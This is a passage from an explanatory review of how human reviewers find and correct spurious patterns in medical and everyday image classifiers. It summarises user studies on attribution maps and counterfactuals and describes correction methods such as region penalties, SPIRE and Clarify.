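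The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm, whose kappa was negative on dermoscopic pictures and whose agreement was also poor on ordinary photographs. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most on both kinds of picture, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. A classifier can therefore respond to changes much as a doctor would and still be less accurate than other classifiers. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only test set that definitely did not overlap with their training data.

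The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a difference mattered to a classifier and in which direction, but they did not agree on how often it appeared. DeGrave concludes that detailed comparisons of these frequencies are probably not meaningful.

Their interpretations could also change. ModelDerm had missed one melanoma, and the version of the image it called malignant was redder. In the 2023 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues compared the redness to the "strawberry pattern" of a different, premalignant growth. In the revised account, they dropped this comparison and noted only that the redness does not match the pink rim sometimes seen in melanoma. Doctors can reasonably revise such a view, but the change suggests that a single pair of images is weak evidence.

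### Tint, brightness and changes too faint to see

DeGrave and colleagues' tinting test supported the dermatologists' observations about colour, and two other ways of tinting the pictures gave consistent results. The largest change in the original test was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it was consistently associated with a malignant result. The preprint presented this as insight into how classifiers might come to perform worse on darker skin. For the revised account, the team also changed the brightness of the photographs in three ways, but the results depended heavily on the method, and the team concluded that the explanation remained unclear.

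Medical training doesn't help much in telling darker skin from dimmer light in a photograph, and a classifier that relies on either would be a concern. Camera makers have often designed exposure and colour settings around light skin, so a classifier that relies on lighting may also work less well for patients with dark skin.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the dermatologists may have overlooked changes that mattered, because how often they reported a difference depended on how easily they could see it as well as on how strongly it affected the classifier. A very faint change might have a large effect on the classifier and never appear in their notes. The dermatologists noticed a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but tinting had its largest effect on DeepDerm. This result fits the warning but is only suggestive, because the classifiers may use their output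 scales differently.

Models can probably use patterns that doctors don't see. They can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists find difficult, and race from X-rays. Researchers who looked for the basis of the race predictions found no clear answer.

The choice of expert matters too, because, as DeGrave notes, a dermoscopy specialist might concentrate on the traditional features of that field. Generators of this kind also rarely make large geometric changes, such as altering the size of a growth, so even a perfect reviewer might not discover from these pictures that a classifier relied on size.

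### Eyeliner and a pale ring

A panel with different kinds of expertise may notice more than two people from the same profession. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) formed such panels at Google to review classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the retina and outer eye and chest X-rays. Their software made short animations that strengthened or weakened one attribute of a picture at a time.

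The panel for chest X-rays had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in how people use computers and a scientist with experience in several medical fields. Two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist for the eye images. The clinicians first described what changed in the animations, and the social scientists then added comments. All the members read one another's notes before meeting to discuss them. The later reviewers had already read the clinicians' descriptions, so they were less independent than the two dermatologists.

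One outer-eye classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The panel noticed that thicker and darker eyeliner made this prediction more likely. The engineers had initially described the attribute as "eye makeup". The medical expert pointed out that women wear makeup more often and also have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a sign of sex. Adding eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which supported this explanation. The social scientists then asked whether the pattern would hold for people with darker skin or lighter eyeliner.

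Another classifier predicted poor control of blood sugar, and one of its attributes was corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar, because they thought diabetes was likely to be less well controlled in older patients. The classifier instead associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar.

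Researchers who knew the data set helped to find a likely explanation. The pictures came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. The team checked how blood sugar and eye disease varied with age in the data, and the results supported this explanation. As with asthma, the explanation depended on what had happened to the patients, but this one required knowledge of a particular screening programme.

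The panel found that darker chest X-rays were more likely to get an "abnormal" result. (Lang and colleagues describe these images as overexposed in their results but refer to underexposure in their abstract.) The radiology explanation was that hospitals often use portable machines to X-ray patients too ill to leave their beds, and the exposure of those images varies more. The classifier may therefore have been responding partly to where the patient was X-rayed.

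None of these studies gave the same pictures to non-experts, so they cannot show how much an expert adds. The eyeliner case offers a hint, because the engineers could see the make-up but needed the medical expert to explain why it would help predict anaemia.

### Artefact or discovery?

The panel could not decide whether some attributes were artefacts of the data or genuine signs:

- **Pale eyelid edges.** These raised the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. They might reflect disease in the oil glands of the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. But medicines, irritants, hygiene and make-up were also possible explanations. This was the weakest of the eight classifiers. Given one patient with high blood sugar and one without, it ranked them correctly 70.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
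- **Visible vessels behind the retina.** More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was male. Earlier research suggested the opposite. The panel thought that differences in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation between the men and women in the data might be responsible. Yet in their discussion, Lang and colleagues present what appears to be the same attribute as a possible lead for new research.
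- **Height of the collarbone.** A higher collarbone made a classifier *less* likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalization rates, so the panel had expected the reverse. In this data set, however, bedside X-rays made up 75.9% of the images of White patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients. This might explain the result, but the panel asked for further investigation.

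The collarbone case shows how easily experts can find a plausible explanation after seeing a result. If the classifier had done the opposite, the panel could have explained that with national hospitalization rates.

A reviewer could avoid such speculation by rejecting every pattern that the medical literature doesn't support. But if a model uses 20 unfamiliar patterns and two of them are real signs of disease, a reviewer who rejects all 20 will be right 90% of the time and miss both new signs.

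An earlier chapter of DeGrave's thesis takes this cautious approach. An attribution map for a COVID-19 classifier highlighted a bubble of gas in the patient's stomach. COVID-19 sometimes causes stomach symptoms, but DeGrave and colleagues found no reports that linked it to such bubbles, so they judged the pattern likely to be spurious. That was probably the right decision for a model meant to diagnose a lung infection, although a lack of published reports can also mean that nobody has looked for a link.

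A dermatologist who dismisses a learned pattern because it is not in the guidelines may miss a useful clue. Earlier studies had suggested that classifiers use sun damage around a growth to recognize certain skin conditions. A later study found that this sign also helped people diagnose one of those conditions, and provided evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles.

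Even so, some of the five skin classifiers treated brown spots as a sign that a growth was benign, which is backwards if the later study is right. A reviewer therefore has to judge both whether a pattern is medically relevant and how the model uses it.

Both teams let some patterns remain unresolved. DeGrave and colleagues say several attributes have "debatable medical relevance". Lang and colleagues treat the panel's explanations as hypotheses and list questions that could test many of them. For the eyelid pattern, they ask whether it would persist if researchers analysed patients separately by age and sex. If it also appeared among men who wore no make-up, for example, make-up could not be the whole explanation. For the collarbone, they suggest separating the X-rays by where the hospital took them.

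Leaving the verdict open like this allows research to continue without putting patients at risk. Lang and colleagues say that their findings do not justify using pale eyelids alone to screen people. The asthma case suggests even more caution, because that pattern was real and doctors could explain it, but it was still unsafe to base treatment on it.

Some potential discoveries may never have reached the panel. The software had found 42 attributes across the eight tasks, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose them, partly by how clear the change was and whether it seemed physiologically plausible. A new sign of disease might well have looked implausible to that expert. Experts also saw some changes in the animations that they could not describe or explain.

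## How often do reviewers overlook a spurious pattern or reject a sound one?

Nobody could check whether Google's panel was right about the eyeliner or the collarbone, because nobody knew for certain what those classifiers had learned. To count reviewers' mistakes, researchers build a model with a fault they have chosen and test whether reviewers notice it. A miss is accepting a model that relies on a spurious pattern, and a false alarm is rejecting a sound pattern or model. In these tests, people often missed faults that nobody had warned them about. Warnings and more elaborate displays sometimes helped, but they could also make people suspicious of sound models.

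### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a signal in the training pictures of only one category, which was "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays. The signal was a blurred background, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a text tag reading "MGH", like those hospitals put on X-rays.

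A network trained on the tagged X-rays can learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever it detects the tag. To check that it had, the researchers took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to other categories. They added the signal and counted how many answers switched:

spurious score = (pictures that switch to the signal's category) / (pictures tested)

Suppose the network assigns 160 untagged X-rays to categories other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag switches 144 of them to "pre-puberty". The score, which measures the network's reliance on the tag, is 144/160, or 0.9.

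Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals in every category. The study therefore compares extremes. A tag that changed the network's prediction only in doubtful cases might give a score of 0.4, and that fault would presumably be harder to notice.

### What the displays showed

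The researchers tested attribution maps, concept vectors and training-point ranking, which lists the training pictures that most influenced a model's answer. They measured three things:

- **Known signal:** whether the display points to the signal when a faulty model gets a picture containing it.
- **Unknown signal:** whether the displays for faulty and normal models differ on ordinary pictures, which may be all that an unsuspecting reviewer opens.
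- **False alarms:** whether the display makes a normal model look as though it uses the signal.

They scored attribution maps with a standard measure of image similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and above 0.75 as high. The table compares four kinds of map with an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Tagged pictures | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
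| Hand X-rays, faulty model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the faulty one, so a reviewer who saw a bright tag would learn little about which model they had. The blurred background hardly showed up, with scores of 0.13 to 0.35 for the faulty models.

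On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four kinds of map had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the faulty and normal models. These maps differed by the researchers' own scale, so their conclusion that maps give no warning of an unknown signal seems a little too strong. But a reviewer usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

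Concept vectors were less prone to false alarms. When the researchers supplied examples of the spurious signals, the vectors revealed the tag and the stripes but did not reveal the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models.

Training-point ranking could also mislead reviewers. When a faulty model was given a tagged picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures had the tag too, but more of them also belonged to the same category as the new picture. A common quality check treats a higher share of same-category pictures as a sign of a better ranking, so a reviewer who relied on it might trust the faulty model more.

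### Why is a known suspect easier to confirm?

A reviewer who already suspects the tag can paste it into a few X-rays and see whether the model's answers change. Without that suspicion, the reviewer first has to come across a tagged picture. If 1% of the pictures have the tag and the reviewer opens 20 at random, the chance that none of them has it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The watermark on the horse pictures was much easier to find by chance because it appeared in about a fifth of them, so the chance of missing it in 20 pictures is about 1%.

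A reviewer who opens a tagged picture may still miss the tag. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the reviewer must also compute the map for the category that goes with the tag. The reviewer then has to pick out the tag from everything else the map marks. With concept vectors, a reviewer can't find the tag by chance, because someone has to think of it first.

Software that proposes concepts could reduce this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried one such method, which starts by cutting each picture into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on medical images, notes that even methods built to detect bias often look for a single type and rely on prior knowledge of it.

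### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. Of these, 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the field, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The team did not report how much the participants knew about dogs, so the results are weak evidence about domain experts.

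The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blinded. Participants saw either one of three displays or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings:

| Display | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, blinded | Faulty model, informed |
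|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blinded participants did not clearly reject the faulty model with any of the displays. Among informed participants, only those who used concept vectors rejected it, with a median of 2.

Blinded participants gave the faulty model a 3 with every display, compared with a 4 when they saw only predictions, and these differences were statistically significant. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who used training-point ranking also gave the sound model a 3. The displays seem to have made people hesitate without helping them identify what was wrong.

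Warnings also lowered ratings of the sound model. Among users of concept vectors, informed users gave it a 3 and blinded users gave it a 4. Among people who saw only predictions, informed users also rated it lower than blinded users did, and they rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of what someone has noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may likewise have spotted the signal and decided it didn't matter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier studies of wrong explanations, which measured trust or the joint accuracy of person and model rather than whether people understood the model.

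### Huskies, wolves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured understanding more directly by asking people to predict a model's answers. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed results from 723 who passed their checks, divided among three tasks.

In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times. Most groups also saw attribution maps while studying, but not during the tests. Half the network's answers were wrong, so people who always predicted the correct animal would score about 50%.

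| Map shown while studying | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Without a map, most people apparently failed to work out the rule even after 15 examples. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map of the important areas, helped most. Three other kinds of map did not improve results significantly.

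This result looks more encouraging than Adebayo's, but the task was easier in two ways. Every picture has a background, so participants didn't need to come across a rare tag. They also saw the network make many mistakes on animals they could recognise, so it was obvious that something was wrong. A reviewer whose test pictures all come from the same source as the training data may see hardly any mistakes.

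Maps also helped people predict how a network sorted leaves from two plant families, though the effect was smaller. The plain gradient map, one of the least useful for the huskies, was among the best for leaves. In the third task, a ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and none of the six kinds of map helped. Colin and colleagues suggest the maps failed because the important regions look alike in both animals and a map shows only where those regions are.

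They also found that standard software tests of how faithfully a map reflects the network did not predict which maps would help people. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Fel concludes that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

### Can a plain grid of pictures do as well?

Sixt and colleagues compared two more elaborate displays with a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to each category. The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of one pair of legs. In pictures where the leg position was ambiguous, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so the network learned to use colour as well.

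The study recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after checking their answers. Each person saw one kind of display and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table shows the share of correct answers, and guessing would yield 50%.

| Attribute | Relevant to the model? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
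| Animal's colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They reduced the share of people who missed the colour pattern from 41% to 18%, but they raised the share who wrongly thought the background mattered from 4% to 21%. The generated pictures had slight changes in background colour, and some people took these as evidence. Changing the background did flip 2.6% of the model's answers, but in no consistent direction.

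Many people missed the colour pattern because they expected a pattern to have no exceptions. One participant reasoned that colour could not be relevant because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way got colour wrong. Spurious patterns in real data usually have exceptions, such as a cow on a beach.

Differences in the concepts tested may explain why concepts did poorly here when concept vectors worked best in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Adebayo and colleagues supplied concepts with known meanings, including the planted signal. Sixt and colleagues used concepts that software had found, and participants had to work out what each one stood for from highlighted pictures. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell from it whether a concept stood for colour or shape.

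Participants in this study were not fully blinded either, because the form listed the five attributes. A reviewer without that list would first have to think of colour on their own.

### What does each kind of mistake cost?

Overlooking a spurious pattern harms the people whose cases the model gets wrong, and the mistake may go unnoticed until conditions change. A reviewer who rejects a sound pattern may make the model less accurate, delay a useful model or discard a new sign of disease.

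Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 patterns, of which 100 are spurious. If they miss spurious patterns as often as Sixt's participants missed colour, and reject sound ones as often as participants wrongly flagged background and posture on average, the results would be:

| Display | Spurious patterns missed | Sound patterns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Picture grid | 41 | 152 |
| Counterfactuals | 18 | 225 |

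The counterfactuals would prevent 23 misses but cause 73 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for a cancer classifier but less so for a fruit sorter. With either display, most of the rejected patterns would be sound, because sound patterns outnumber spurious ones nine to one. A second check of the rejected patterns would therefore correct many false alarms, but it would not find any of the spurious patterns that reviewers had missed.

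The example leaves out mistakes about whether a pattern is acceptable, because Sixt's participants judged only whether the model used it.

People can reject a sound pattern because the display looks untidy. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated system for spotting danger on railways. Each decision came with snippets of other pictures that supposedly showed what the system had recognised. For a picture of children playing football beside a track, a good set of snippets might show people doing various things beside a track, because the danger comes from the track and not the football.

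Müller expected people to value this kind of generalisation, but they rated it lower than snippets that matched the picture exactly, and about the same as snippets that consistently showed the wrong activity. They noticed when the snippets got people's position relative to the track wrong. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and railway staff might have judged differently. Still, a reviewer who prefers snippets that look consistent could mark down a model for ignoring a detail it should ignore.

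### Does it matter which pictures come first?

Reviewers might become too trusting after seeing several good explanations in a row, or too suspicious after several bad ones. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues reported such effects in 2021, but their participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the model.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this on people correcting a model's explanations. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

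In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 pictures, and 60% of the boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. People's corrections were almost equally good in all three groups, scoring 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 on how much of the true face area their boxes covered.

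Order most clearly affected how people judged wrong boxes on difficult pictures. People who had seen most of the errors early agreed with these boxes slightly less, with an average overlap of 0.19 compared with 0.24 in each of the other groups, a statistically significant difference. They rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness no differently from the other groups, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

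In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and everyone saw the same pictures in the second. The first session had no significant effect on trust or on agreement in the second session, which averaged 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61. It had a small effect on the quality of corrections, which for wrong boxes averaged 0.68 among people who had started with the worst model and 0.70 among those who had started with the best.

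These null results carry some weight because the researchers planned for enough participants to detect small-to-medium effects. However, they told participants that the model had been updated between sessions, which may have encouraged participants to judge it afresh. The task also didn't require participants to judge whether a pattern was acceptable, since everyone knew that the box should enclose a face.

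The difficulty of the pictures mattered much more than their order. In the first experiment, people's overlap with *correct* boxes averaged 0.92 on easy pictures but only 0.67 on difficult ones, so they were evidently moving many boxes that were already in the right place. Shuffling the pictures is an easy precaution, but giving reviewers clearer pictures would probably prevent more false alarms.

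### Do newer displays or real experts do better?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that the 2022 result is out of date, although they test somewhat different things. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani showed 83 lay people a model that predicted who would pass the US bar exam for lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

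One group saw only the profiles of eight candidates, the model's predictions and basic information about who built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed which attributes the model used. People in the third group followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people reported a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information.

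Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people partly did. This isn't surprising, because Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out anything that would expose it. Irrelevant detail also made people less suspicious, which is more worrying.

Fluent written explanations may have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. People found one type of explanation most helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, even though the researchers had generated it independently of the model's reasoning. This study concerned wrong answers, but a spurious pattern that produces right answers should be no easier to notice.

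*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting spurious correlations is still a significant challenge. Sparse autoencoders are a newer method that tries to split a network's activity into features that each stand for one thing. They have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data unlike the training set.

People can help find spurious patterns when they know what to look for and the patterns are described in plain words. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) told six people that they were looking for spurious concepts and asked them to pick these out. For one type of bird classifier, the concepts were short phrases such as "beach", "forest" and "hooked seabird beak". Choosing the backgrounds from such a list is far easier than finding an unnamed tag.

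The evidence on experts is more limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The study tested diagnosis, not whether the surgeons would have noticed a model that relied on the wrong part of the scan.

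Experts may also get less information from a display than its designers intend. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is a clinical study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The study provided two kinds of explanation, but participants rated them similarly and used their names interchangeably.

Knowing the field doesn't reliably protect people from a model's mistakes either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts were more sceptical of a model's advice than non-experts but made similar levels of error when the advice was wrong. A dermatologist knows that a purple ink mark is a bad reason to diagnose cancer, but can reject the pattern only after noticing that the model uses it.

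## How is a reviewer's verdict used to correct the data or the model?

After a reviewer calls a pattern spurious, someone still has to remove it from the model. Doctors can redraw a curve in an additive model, but an image network has no single number for "watermark" that someone could set to zero, so developers have to correct it indirectly. They can penalise the network for using the pattern in further training, change the training pictures or how much each one counts, or alter the network's internal activity.

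### A penalty for using the wrong region

In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called "right for the right reasons". A person marks the regions of each training picture that should not matter, and training then penalises the network for responding to them. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used a modified version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

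L = −Σ_n Σ_k c_k y_nk log(ŷ_nk) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂h_nd Σ_k c_k log(ŷ_nk))² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term penalizes wrong answers. y_nk is 1 if picture n belongs to category k and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to that category, and c_k adjusts for categories of unequal size. The second term penalizes the network for relying on positions the person marked as irrelevant. A_nd is 1 if the person marked position d and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to the network's activity h at that position. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. Ross and colleagues measured the response to the pixels, while Schramowski and colleagues measured the response to activity in the last layer that preserves location in the picture.

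Suppose a picture shows a leaf on a dish, and the model's response is 0.9 to the dish and 0.2 to the leaf. If a person has marked only the dish as irrelevant, the penalty is λ₁ × 0.9², or 0.81λ₁, and the leaf adds nothing. If further training reduces the dish response to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01λ₁. Ross and colleagues advised choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms of the loss are roughly similar in size.

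### Sugar beet on agar

Schramowski and colleagues used this penalty on a network for detecting Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. They sprayed plants with spores, cut small discs from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They took ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some people can't see. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots, yet a network trained on the hyperspectral images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected discs) of 99%, which the researchers thought was suspiciously good.

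Attribution maps showed that the network relied on the leaf tissue of healthy discs but on the agar around infected ones, even when the disease spots were clearly visible. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the researchers applied this rule to every picture using masks that separated leaf from background. They describe this as a simulated interaction because the biologist did not correct the maps one by one.

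| Test pictures | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral | 99% | 95% |
| Ordinary colour | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

On the original hyperspectral pictures, the correction lowered accuracy by four percentage points, as expected when the answer can be predicted from the agar. The last two rows are a fairer test because the researchers had overwritten the agar. In the most severe case, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. However, these pictures are artificial, and the researchers had no separate set of leaves without the fault.

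The correction did not fully work for the colour network, which kept using the background with every setting the researchers tried. Most of the useful differences between healthy and diseased tissue are at wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record. A penalty can discourage a spurious pattern, but the pictures must also contain a valid pattern for the network to use.

The same team corrected a network that relied on the watermark in the horse photographs. The network stopped using the watermark, but its test accuracy on five categories fell from 78% to 73%.

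If a model has no gradients to penalise, developers can instead add copies of training pictures with the irrelevant part randomised and the label unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues tried this on small pictures of clothing with a patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the label in training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one altered copy of each picture, and 85% with three copies, which was also the accuracy with the penalty. These results assume perfect feedback, because a program simulated the human reviewer.

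### Tennis rackets without people

Developers can also change the training set so that the spurious pattern no longer predicts the label. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar built a tool for this called SPIRE (*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, 2021) and tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In COCO, 99% of the pictures with a tennis racket also contain a person. A network trained on COCO detected 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without people.

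SPIRE measured the network's reliance on people by hiding the people in pictures that contained both a racket and a person. This changed the network's prediction about the racket 63% of the time. SPIRE repeated the test for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding the second object changed the prediction about the first at least 40% of the time. A user then labels each pattern as valid or spurious. Labeling is much quicker than interpreting maps because each pattern is a pair of names and a percentage.

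Some of the 29 patterns would have been hard to guess from the data. People appear in 54% of pictures with toothbrushes, the same share as in the whole collection, but the network still relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes. The network had also learned that a cat makes a tie less likely. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation in the data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn a spurious pattern.

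Once the user has rejected a pattern, SPIRE adds altered pictures until the spurious object no longer helps to predict the main one. In a set of 200 pictures, it might make these changes:

| What the picture contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

Before the change, 90% of the pictures with a person contain a racket. Afterwards, 50% do, the same share as among pictures without a person.

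The alterations can introduce a new spurious pattern. If SPIRE only covered people with grey boxes in pictures with rackets, every grey box would appear beside a racket, and the network could learn to predict a racket from a grey box. Where possible, SPIRE therefore makes equal numbers of altered pictures with and without the main object. This isn't possible when the task is to tell runways from streets, for example, because deleting an object doesn't turn one into the other.

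Across the full collection, average precision rose only modestly on balanced data, from 46.2% to 47.3%, and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data. In the runway task, where hiding aeroplanes changed 50.7% of the answers, average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data and fell from 95.0% to 92.8% on the original data. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted the aeroplanes as evidence of a runway, since the correction makes the model slightly worse if it will only ever be used on images of busy airports.

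### A short phrase from a non-expert

Region penalties and SPIRE's main version both need outlines of objects or regions, which take a long time to draw. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) needs only a few words from each user. It shows pictures from one category, with those the model classified correctly on the left and those it misclassified on the right. The user describes what is different about the misclassified pictures, for example "forest" or "men". CLIP then scores how well each picture matches the phrase, and the program shows how well the phrase separates correct predictions from errors, so the user can try another phrase.

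The program uses the chosen phrase to split that category's training pictures into a matching group and a non-matching group. It then retrains the last layer to minimise whichever group's average error is larger:

max(error on matching pictures, error on other pictures)

If the two groups' errors are 0.9 and 0.2, only the 0.9 counts, so the network can't improve its result by getting better at the easy group.

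In the study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two data sets, the Waterbirds pictures and the CelebA faces.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with balanced categories | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average non-expert | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
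| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the model performs worst on, but it needs a group label for every picture. The best non-experts matched its performance using a few words.

The average non-expert's results are less impressive. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.4 points while average accuracy fell by 11.9. On CelebA, the gain over ordinary training was 52.6 points, but balancing the blond and non-blond categories alone would have achieved 34.7 of those. The figures also use each person's best phrase, which the researchers chose by worst-group accuracy. A user without group labels couldn't make that choice and might use a less helpful phrase, such as "wings" or "shoulders".

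Reviewers can describe where a model fails without judging a pattern to be spurious. Some participants noticed that the model made mistakes on dark blond and bleached hair. Those mistakes may come from disagreement about what counts as blond, which giving those pictures extra weight won't resolve.

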